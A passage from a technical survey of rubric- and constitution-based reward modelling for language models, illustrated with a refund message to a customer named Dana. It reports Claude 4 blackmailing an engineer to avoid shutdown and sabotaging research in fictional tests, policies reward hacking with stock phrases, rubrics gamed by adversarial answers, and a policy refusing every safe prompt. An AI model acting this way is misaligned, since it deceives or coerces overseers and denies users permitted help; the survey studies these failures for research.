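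where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a_j and b_j from the prompt and the criterion's text, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains an answer's whole pattern of passes and failures, given a prior assumption about how quality is distributed. Failing a very easy criterion or passing a very hard one moves the estimate most, so two answers with the same point total can get different rewards.

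This gave a modest improvement over the weighted average, with one training run per condition. The discrimination values may not have contributed much to that improvement. When the team predicted each verdict from an answer's other verdicts, the predictions scored 79.4 with every discrimination fixed at 1 and 79.5 when it could vary. Guessing would score 50.

The method also assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. This may not hold for thanking Dana if warm messages tend to leave out facts, as B does. Discrimination measures how much a criterion reveals about overall quality, which can differ from how much the developer cares about it. A company may care a great deal about avoiding unauthorised compensation, but the criterion will have little influence on the reward if otherwise good messages promise compensation as often as poor ones.

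### Criteria written for each pair of answers

The Open Rubric System of Jia and colleagues leaves most of the writing until the answers exist. It picks one rollout in the group at random as an anchor and compares each of the others with it. For 16 rollouts this takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 120. In each comparison, the judge first identifies how the two answers differ. It then follows the fixed meta-rubric to write weighted criteria for those differences, and gives each criterion a verdict v_k from −2 (much worse than the anchor) to +2 (much better). Code outside the judge combines the verdicts:

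$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the judge compares A with the anchor, B, and writes criteria for the date (weight 5), the single apology (3) and warmth (2). If A gets +2, +2 and −1, its score is (10 + 6 − 2)/10 = 1.4. The apology criterion covers B's repeated apologies, which the four-item rubric doesn't. But the judge may write different criteria when it compares C with B. Requirements that code can test remain separate and apply to one answer at a time. The developer can use them to add or subtract reward or to reject an answer.

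The system still depends on human preferences. Jia and colleagues add, delete and modify criteria in the general meta-rubric, and keep the versions that agree best with about 2,000 labelled pairs.

### Checking a specification before training

A direct way to check rubrics is to test whether a judge picks the better of two answers more often with the rubrics than without. Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,147 pairs of answers for *RubricBench*, and annotators wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. The pairs are deliberately hard, and in many of them the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident.

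DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the better answer 38.8% of the time with no rubric, 57.8% with a rubric it wrote itself and 84.9% with a human-written one. The human rubric's advantage was 27 points over the self-written rubric and 46 points over no rubric. Across seven judges, the gap between human and self-written rubrics ranged from 22 to 28 points. For five of them, a self-written rubric added less than 5 points compared with no rubric.

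The generated rubrics often missed requirements that the prompt did not state. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, while the generated rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Across five generation methods, the generated rubrics covered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. More than half of the generated criteria matched no human one, though that does not make them wrong, since the annotators listed only essentials. Generating more rubrics for the same prompt did not help. Gemini-3-Flash stayed near 57% however many it sampled, but reached 75% with two human criteria. Stronger models released since these tests may write better rubrics.

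A generated rubric can also be worse than none. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone. It rose to 66.8% when the rubric writer also saw eight sample answers. But Llama 3.1 405B scored only 56.0% with rubrics written using sample answers, slightly below its 57.4% with no rubric.

GPT-4o's 73.3% with correlation-based weights also depended on refining the criteria. Shen and colleagues split any criterion that more than two sample answers met, removed near-duplicates, and dropped criteria that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's. That last filter could discard a useful criterion, such as one for brevity, if the strong model's answers tend to be long-winded.

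Rubrics written from the prompt alone do not always do this badly. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested them on JudgeBench, where they scored between 54% and 71% on its four parts. That study used different models and gave half credit for ties, which are likely when a rubric has few criteria. Weng and colleagues also wrote rubrics from the prompt alone and raised a judge's score on RewardBench 2, a similar test, from 80.0 to 85.1, although their reward also included checkers and a holistic score. Developers should therefore test their own rubric writer and judge together, on labelled pairs similar to the training prompts.

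Accuracy on pairs shows that a set of rubrics is failing but not what to fix. Researchers at Snorkel AI developed RIFT, a taxonomy of possible rubric faults, from expert critiques of 85 rubrics. Dixit and Hosseini use the original version, which lists eight faults.

| Fault | Meaning | Example for Dana's message |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses a vague term with no standard for it | "Is professional" |
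| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one item | "States the delay, gives the date and apologises once" |
| Ungrounded | Requires a check without the facts needed to make it | "Gives the correct date" |
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing, or is stricter than the prompt | "Explains the cause of the delay" |
| Missing criteria | Omits a requirement of the prompt | Nothing about apologising only once |
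| Hackable | Allows a high score through padding | "Has at least five reassuring sentences" |
| Low-signal | Gives good and poor answers nearly the same score | Only "mentions the refund" and "is polite" |
| Redundant | Counts the same thing more than once | "Gives the new date" and "says when the money will arrive" |

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that lists nine faults. It treats misaligned and rigid as separate faults, drops low-signal and adds miscalibrated weighting. Dana's rubric has at least two of these faults. It has no criterion for the single apology, and it gives the date less weight than the ban on promising compensation.

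Aich and colleagues looked for miscalibrated weights in 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and computing tasks. Of the 48 they could score, 10 gave more weight to criteria that a panel considered less essential. A language model played all five members of that panel, so some of these cases may be the model's mistakes rather than the experts'. Aich and colleagues also calculated the share of the score an answer keeps if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. The worst case in each rubric averaged 95%. Under Dana's rubric, an answer that fails only the date criterion keeps 76%.

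Language models are not yet reliable at finding these faults. When Dixit and Hosseini had five models check the same rubrics, the share labelled hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in good rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 named the right fault, or correctly reported none, 56.7% of the time. It correctly reported no fault in 18% of the undamaged rubrics. A classifier using their numerical measures reached 75%, but it compared each damaged rubric with its clean original, which a developer would not have. A person still has to read at least a sample of the rubrics.

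Yang and colleagues test a rubric by attacking it. One model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but still fail the task, and a second model confirms that the defect is real and serious. A third revises the rubric, and the revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria survive. Dana's rubric would not last one round:

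> Dana, your refund has not arrived because you filled in the form wrongly. It will reach you on 14 March. Thank you for your patience.

This message meets all four criteria and scores 1.0, higher than A, even though it blames the customer and never apologises. A repair would add one criterion against blaming the customer and another requiring an apology. Across nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics written directly from the prompt averaged 70.1% accuracy. This process raised the average to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. However, the attacker gets at most seven rounds per prompt, while a policy in training can make many more attempts.

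## Using a written constitution as the source of the criteria

When a model writes a separate rubric for every prompt, the rubrics may be inconsistent. The rubric for one refund notice might include a criterion against promising compensation while the rubric for the next does not. A constitution lets the developer settle such values once for all prompts, but the developer still needs a way to turn a principle such as "be honest" into a score for a particular answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several ways of doing this since 2022.

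### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to make an assistant harmless without any human labels of harm. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would comply with dangerous requests. The first stage produced better answers for it to copy:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
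2. The trainer draws one of 16 principles at random, and the model criticises its own answer under that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the faults. Steps 2 and 3 run four times for each prompt, with a new draw each time.
4. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage built the reward:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
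2. A second model, the feedback model, sees both answers with one randomly drawn principle and gives a probability that each is the better one. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The developers train a preference model, which is another name for a single reward model, on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
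4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against that model.

The values are written down, but the scorer is a single learned model that does not take the principles as input. Suppose the first answer has a 90% chance of being better under one principle and a 40% chance under another. The model can only fit the average, 65%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.62. Each prompt gets one comparison under one principle, so the averaging happens across similar prompts. During reinforcement learning, nobody can trace a score back to a principle. Changing a principle means relabelling the comparisons and retraining the scorer, although a model can do the relabelling instead of people.

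Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the team told evaluators to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older human labels came from a period when workers rewarded evasiveness. Training for too long produced reward hacking, in which the policy added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

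Later work has looked at which principles to include. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical selection method to cut 58 Anthropic principles to 15 before training. Other researchers instead recover principles from preference data.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how much detail a constitution needs. They trained two 175-billion-parameter preference models on the same prompts and answer pairs, changing only the principles used to label the pairs. One set had four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. The other had nine phrasings of a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

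On some traits the broad principle did nearly as well as the specific ones. It did worst on statements insisting that an AI has its own identity, where the model based on it rated the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. If that is right, a broad principle works only to the extent that the labelling model can relate it to the trait being judged.

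The broad principle also covered things that nobody had listed. A preference model trained with it on a wider set of 97,706 prompts recognised ordinary harmful answers better than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. The team then used this model as a reward, together with human comparisons about helpfulness. The resulting policy was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained with the 2022 method, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. Without the helpfulness comparisons, the policy became evasive after about 250 training steps.

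The broad principle worked only at the largest model size, which is probably less of an obstacle for today's models. A more lasting problem is that the meaning of "best for humanity" depends on the model's interpretation. Kundu and colleagues expect that interpretation to reflect the culture, language and period of the pretraining data, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that developers may struggle to detect such a bias before release. Specific principles gave better control over particular harms. For Dana's refund message, "do what's best for humanity" gives a judge almost no reason to prefer A, which includes a date, to B, which apologizes three times.

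### Rules chosen by the type of prompt

OpenAI's rule-based rewards use much more specific text and apply it directly during reinforcement learning. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) sort prompts into three types by their ideal response: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for cases such as self-harm, and full compliance. Each type has its own rules for which of a fixed set of propositions should be true of the answer. In a brief refusal, for example, "contains a short apology" is desirable and "contains judgmental language" is undesirable.

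A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x, y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x, y) + \sum_{i} w_i\, \phi_i(x, y)$$

Here R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ_i is one of these probabilities or a combination of them, and w_i is its weight. The developers fit the weights on artificial examples that the rules have already ranked, using the loss

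$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{tot}}(x, y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness reward model gives a dangerous answer 3 and a proper refusal 1. The rules then have to shift the gap by 3 points in favour of the refusal, so that it leads by 1. Fitting the weights this way lets the rules outweigh the reward model where the two conflict. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

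OpenAI compared three policies, with researchers on the team judging the answers without knowing which policy had written them.

| Reward | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 score (combines the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Reward model trained with human safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness reward model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

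The model trained with the rules was slightly less safe but refused needlessly far less often. The two safety rewards differed in their data as well as in how they applied the rules, so the table alone does not show that direct scoring caused the improvement.

An earlier failure in the same project better shows what can go wrong when written instructions pass through a reward model. The annotators had detailed guidelines, but only a third of their data for safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example. The first reward model therefore scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers, and the policy refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The team had to add refusals by hand to get the usable baseline in the table. Rule-based rewards penalize a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

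The method needs a capable grader. The largest model correctly judged 93.6% of the propositions in a hand-labelled set, and the smallest 43.8%. The method suits behaviour that people can describe in short, easily judged statements, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay.

Fixed rules can also be irrelevant to the prompt. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of applying an animal protection rule to a conversation about cybercrime. Its method selects rules for each case and rates an answer by the probability of "yes, this follows the rule" minus the probability of "no", since both probabilities fall when the rule doesn't apply.

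OpenAI has since changed the behaviour it trains for. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that a choice between full compliance and refusal works badly for subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. The newer training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. OpenAI used it for GPT-5 and reported that the model was safer and substantially more helpful than the refusal-trained o3.

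### Showing the judge the relevant text

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the written safety rules to the policy and also shows them to the judge. It starts with a reasoning model trained only for helpfulness:

1. The developers put the safety rules for the prompt's category, such as self-harm or illegal activity, in front of the model, which reasons about them and answers.
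2. A judge that can see the same rules filters out poor examples.
3. The developers remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them unaided.
4. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers with the rules in view.

In Constitutional AI, the written principles affect the reward only through the labels used to train the reward model. When the criteria for each prompt come from a constitution, the relevant text is present every time a response is scored, although a model still has to interpret it. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted more malicious prompts and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o. But o1 can also reason at greater length than GPT-4o, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

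OpenAI also applied the method to the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B after o1, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a later method for training reasoning models to be safe, provides a more direct test of showing text to the judge. Its judge's scores were significantly closer to human annotators' scores when the judge was given written guidelines for evaluating the reasoning and the answer.

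### From two principles to a rubric

Rules for a category still leave a step between the text and a particular prompt. In the notation of the survey by Shan and Shao, that step goes from the constitution, the prior P(R), to a rubric drawn from P(R|x). If a system can write several different rubrics for the same prompt, the reward is an average over them, which in simplified form is

$$r(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{R_x \sim P(R \mid x)}\big[\, r_{R_x}(x, y)\, \big]$$

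where r_{R_x}(x, y) is the score of answer y under rubric R_x. Most systems write one rubric and use it as if it were the only possible one. The survey places Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment at the other extreme, where the criteria are the same fixed principles whatever the prompt. That suits Constitutional AI, but OpenAI chooses its rules by safety category, so deliberative alignment does condition on the prompt to some extent.

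Dana's message is an example of the conditioning. The principle "be honest" gives the criterion "states plainly that the refund is delayed", which A meets but B does not, because B only hints at the delay. The principle "be considerate of the person affected" gives "includes the new date", because Dana may be counting on the money, and "acknowledges the wait". Neither principle leads to a limit of one apology. Consideration alone might even favour B for apologising three times, so the rubric writer has to take that limit from the prompt.

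A harder question arises because A also tells Dana that she does not need to do anything. The prompt contains nothing to support this. Honesty could justify a criterion that the message "makes no claim the prompt does not support", while consideration could justify one that it "tells Dana whether she needs to act". Let message E be just the first two sentences of A, which give the delay, the date and the apology. A and E both meet the three criteria above, so with equal weights the fourth decides between them:

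| Fourth criterion | A | E |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no claim the prompt does not support | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Tells Dana whether she needs to act | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If the writer chooses the honesty criterion with probability q, the average reward is 1 − 0.25q for A and 0.75 + 0.25q for E. A scores higher when q is below one half, and E scores higher when it is above. A system that writes a single rubric would train the policy towards one of them without revealing that the choice was close. If the rubric includes both criteria, A and E tie unless the criteria have different weights. The two principles don't resolve this, so somebody has to rank honesty against consideration for this case or find out whether Dana needs to do anything.

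Leaving out this step also has a drawback. Shan and Shao point out that fixed principles work only if they transfer across prompts, and the generic list that Gunjal and colleagues tested did worse than per-prompt rubrics.

### Anthropic's current constitution

Anthropic now uses a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it published in January. The document runs to about 20,000 words, and the company uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. It explains the reasons for its values and gives advice on difficult trade-offs, such as honesty against compassion, the kind of conflict that Dana's message raises. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude to read and treats it as the final authority over any other training.

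*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what training from a written constitution can do. The work was prompted by Claude 4's behavior in fictional tests where it acted on its own with tools. It sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools.

The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 artificial cases that closely resembled the tests and in which the model declined to misbehave. They then had a model write new answers under instructions that encouraged it to reason about its ethics, and removed the instructions before training. Finally, they tried very different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in line with the constitution. The rates below are averages over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research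 and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data added | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

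Examples of good behaviour alone therefore taught the model little, even when they closely resembled the tests. Explaining the behaviour worked much better. The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, and the model trained on it also did best overall on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests had not reduced misbehaviour on broader assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included cases like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those cases.

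The constitution's text seems to account for much of the advice data's effect. In the last step of producing that data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

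The team also tried selecting the training cases by their scores from Anthropic's general preference model, which is a single reward model. This worked even worse than having a judge check that the model had not misbehaved. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for these situations, which were unlike ordinary chat.

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, although Kutasov and colleagues saw similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. They do not claim that teaching principles would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. They list "finding a way to ensure rewards are consistent with the constitution" among the methods still needed.

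## Training a reward model to write its own criteria

Developers train generative reward models on preference data and apply the same model to every prompt, as with other single reward models, but many of these models write their own criteria before each judgement. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) groups rubric-based reward models by whether people, another model or the reward model itself writes the criteria. When the reward model writes them, training can improve both the criteria and the judging, if the training signal rewards good criteria.

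### How DeepSeek-GRM works

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, built DeepSeek-GRM with researchers at Tsinghua University in 2025. Before training it, Liu and colleagues tested whether written principles help a model judge answers. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. The team then kept only the principles that had led GPT-4o to the right scores, and its accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, the model they later trained, went from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter relied on the correct answers, so the filtered results overstate what a model could gain by choosing principles unaided, but they suggest that a model could benefit from learning to write better principles.

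The training has four steps:

1. The model writes principles, critiques and scores for a prompt with one or more answers, and the team samples several of these outputs for each case.
2. They discard outputs that rank the wrong answer first, along with cases the model always gets right. They also sample some outputs with the best answer revealed in the prompt.
3. They fine-tune the model on the outputs that remain.
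4. They continue with GRPO, treating the reward model as the policy. It writes new principles, critiques and scores, and receives

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the preferred answer scores higher than every other} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If there is only one answer, its score must match a known rating. In both cases the reward depends only on the final scores, so training improves the principles and critiques only insofar as better ones lead to more accurate scores. Revealing the best answer in step 2 sometimes led the model to take shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

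Because the principles can differ between runs, developers can run the trained model k times on the same answers, shuffling their order, and add up the scores. A second model, the meta reward model, estimates whether each run's principles and critique led to a correct judgement, and only the scores from the better-rated runs are added. Here are four made-up runs on the two refund messages to Dana, where A gives the date and B is warmer but omits it.

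| Main principles | A | B | Meta reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and sympathy | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Completeness and accuracy | 9 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Clarity and following instructions | 8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Politeness and length | 7 | 7 | 0.4 |

If all four runs count, A wins 30 to 25, an average lead of 1.25 points per run. If only the two runs with the highest meta reward count, A wins 17 to 10, an average lead of 3.5 points. The meta reward model is itself an ordinary scalar model, which outputs a single number, so the choice of which written principles to trust depends on weights that nobody can read.

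### Results against a scalar model

Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry reward model from the same base model on all the compatible data, so their comparison is better controlled than most. The figures below are accuracy percentages. PPE Correctness uses tasks with checkable answers, while PPE Preference uses human choices.

| Model | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
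|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 runs | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one run, DeepSeek-GRM scored 1.3 points higher on average than the Bradley-Terry model. It was 11 points better on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness, but 7 points worse on checkable tasks. Even with 32 runs and filtering, it scored lower than the Bradley-Terry model on both PPE tests.

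The team reports that accuracy rises from 67.9% for one randomly sampled run by 2.7 points with eight runs and by 4.9 points with 32 runs and filtering. A developer who runs the model only once would normally have it choose the most likely token at each step, which gives 69.9%. Compared with that baseline, eight runs add 0.7 points and 32 filtered runs add 2.9. Repeated runs don't improve a scalar model because it gives the same input the same score, but each extra run of DeepSeek-GRM requires generating another full critique.

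### Four other ways to train the criteria

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to classify each prompt as chat or reasoning before it compares two answers. For chat, the model writes weighted criteria, justifies them and judges the answers against them. For reasoning, which includes mathematics and code, it solves the problem itself and judges the answers against its solution. They call this procedure a chain of rubrics. The model first trains on about 8,700 explanations, written by stronger models, of why the preferred answer was better. It then trains with GRPO, receiving a reward of +1 for picking the preferred answer and −1 for picking the other.

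*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a rubric writer and a judge. To make training data, the team gives a large model a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, and the model writes criteria that explain the preference. Some are hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a word limit, and others are general principles, such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using these criteria, and the team discards the rubric if the model chooses the rejected answer. The rubric writer learns to produce the remaining rubrics from the prompt alone, and the judge learns to apply them. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 70.1% across a set of benchmarks. The same base model scored 57.7% when it was prompted to write rubrics and judge without this training.

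Most rubrics in the OpenRubrics data have at least seven criteria, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CDRRM* that many of these are redundant. In their method, a large model first analyses each answer separately and quotes the words in the prompt and answer that support each finding. It then writes a short rubric explaining the difference between the two analyses, and the team again keeps only rubrics that lead to the preferred answer. The rubric writer needs only 3,000 training examples and sees both answers when it writes. With its rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter judge with no extra training averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks. Training the judge as well raised this to 87.0%.

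OpenRubrics and CDRRM train the rubric writer by imitation, so it never learns from the mistakes of the particular judge that will use its rubrics. Rubric-ARM, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trains the two to work together. After an initial stage of imitation, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x),\; o \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2, r)}\big[\mathbb{1}[o = o^*]\big]$$

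Here the writer π_r produces rubric r for prompt x, the judge π_j uses that rubric to choose between answers y₁ and y₂, and the quantity in brackets is 1 if the judge's choice o matches the preference label o*. Training first improves the judge with the writer fixed, then the writer with the judge fixed. If both changed at once, each would be adapting to a model that was also changing.

Xu and colleagues train the judge first in every round because its updates are less noisy overall than the writer's. They prove this holds as long as the writer's gradients are not much smaller than the judge's. With the rubric fixed, the noise in the judge's updates comes only from its own uncertainty and is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its chance of choosing correctly. The writer's updates have additional noise because p also changes from rubric to rubric.

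| Model | What the criteria writer sees | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Prompt and answers | Whether the preferred answer scores highest |
| RM-R1 | Prompt and both answers | Explanations from stronger models, then whether it picks the preferred answer |
| OpenRubrics | Prompt only | Rubrics that led a large model to the preferred answer |
| CDRRM | Prompt and both answers | The same, with rubrics drawn from quoted evidence |
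| Rubric-ARM | Prompt only | Whether the judge picks the preferred answer when using the rubric |

Rubric-based models have also beaten scalar ones on average. In the CDRRM comparison, the fully trained 8-billion-parameter CDRRM averaged 87.0%, while the best scalar model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 81.4%. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench, by 95.1% to 92.0%. Most of CDRRM's advantage came from RM-Bench, especially its hardest pairs, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. CDRRM scored 81.0% on those pairs and the scalar model scored 44.8%. The comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which is much less likely than earlier scalar models to choose the worse answer in such pairs.

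### Criteria that explain the labels

All five methods select criteria because they predict preferences, and a preference can be wrong. Suppose a hurried rater preferred B for its warmth. Asked to explain that choice, a model might write "expresses sympathy for the wait". The criterion "gives 14 March as the new date" favors A, so a filter that checks rubrics against the rater's label would reject it. Nothing in the training corrects the mistake, but a developer could notice it more easily by reading the rubric than by examining a scalar model.

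In OpenRubrics, the labels for the science and medical prompts come from two scalar reward models that ranked the answers. The rubrics for those prompts therefore explain the models' rankings, and any bias in the rankings can reappear as a reasonable-sounding criterion.

Comparing two answers also reveals little about faults that neither contains. If no training answer promised Dana compensation, a criterion against promising it would not help predict any label. A developer who wants that criterion would have to add it by hand or collect answers that make such promises.

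### Whether the criteria determine the score

A model can also write sensible criteria without using them. If it already prefers response A for its length or style, it can mark A as better on every criterion and still earn the full reward if A is the correct choice. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for this by comparing a model's verdict on each criterion with reference verdicts drawn from detailed human feedback.

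| Training | Correct final choices | Correct verdicts on individual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a larger model | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| With a reward for the final choice | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| With rewards for the criteria as well | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the final choice made the model better at choosing but worse at judging the individual criteria. This is the strongest evidence that the usual training signal can turn the written evaluation into a justification for a choice the model has already made.

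Their remedy, STEP-GRM, adds a separate model, the probe, which judges one criterion at a time without seeing the rest of the rubric or the final choice. The probe's weights stay fixed, so it cannot adapt to the model being trained. That model gets an extra reward equal to the share of criteria on which its verdict (A, B or a tie) matches the probe's. Suppose the model prefers A on all four criteria in Dana's earlier rubric. The probe should agree about the date, choose B for thanking Dana, and call the other two ties. The model would then get full reward for choosing A overall but only 0.25 for its verdicts on the criteria.

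STEP-GRM also trains the model towards good reference rubrics, which it does not have when it is deployed. Without the probe's reward, accuracy on individual criteria fell to 56.5%, so the probe accounts for most of the improvement. But a Qwen model organised the human feedback into reference verdicts, and the probe was trained on verdicts from another Qwen model, so some of the measured gain may reflect tendencies that these models share.

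Removing criteria gives less direct evidence. DeepSeek-GRM's average fell from 69.9% to 67.5% without its principles, so they contribute. For RM-R1, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on RewardBench from 85.8% to 89.5%, and writing rubrics added only 0.6 points more. Its claim to follow its rubrics faithfully is supported by a case study comparing two answers about sickle-cell disease. CDRRM randomly removed one to three criteria from the rubrics in earlier training data, retrained the judge, and reports that its accuracy changed by less than half a point. CDRRM concludes that the criteria were redundant, but the same result would appear if the judge made little use of them.

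CLoud, an earlier design, is a clearer case of criteria that merely accompany a score. It writes a critique, then produces the score with a scalar output layer. When Liu and colleagues sampled it eight times, the critiques varied a lot but the scores hardly changed, and combining them added only 0.3 points.

A better test is to change the rubric while keeping the answers fixed. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) gave trained judges good and poor rubrics for the same 300 difficult pairs. A judge built from Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one, so the text clearly affects the choice. But the rubric writer was given both answers, and GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the other. The good rubrics may therefore have contained clues to the preferred answer, and this test can't distinguish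 a judge that used those clues from one that applied the criteria. OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM avoid this problem because their rubric writers are given only the prompt.

Other judges respond much less to the text of a criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and had Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model prompted to judge but not trained for it, grade the same answers again. Its verdict reversed only 16.8% of the time for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since an answer that gives no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". Such cases are unlikely to explain most of the unchanged verdicts, because the judge also failed to reverse its verdict 62.3% of the time when the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed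 from meeting it to violating it.

Stronger judges seem to depend more on the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) kept the rubric and an adversarial answer fixed and switched the judge among three Claude models. This changed how the answer compared with a baseline in only 4 of 60 cases. By contrast, in 27 of 45 difficult tasks, whether Claude Opus's rubric could be exploited depended on which rubric the researchers sampled.

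### Training the scorer to doubt a rubric

If a judge follows its rubric, a poor rubric can make it worse than having none. C2, short for "cooperative yet critical", trains the judge to recognise this. Kawabata and Sugawara begin with ordinary preference pairs and have the base model write 16 rubrics for each. They then measure how each rubric changes the judge's margin, which is the log of its probability for the preferred answer minus the log of its probability for the other. With m₀ as the margin without a rubric, they sort each rubric r as follows:

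$$\text{helpful: } m(r) > \max(0, m_0) \qquad\qquad \text{misleading: } m(r) < \min(0, m_0)$$

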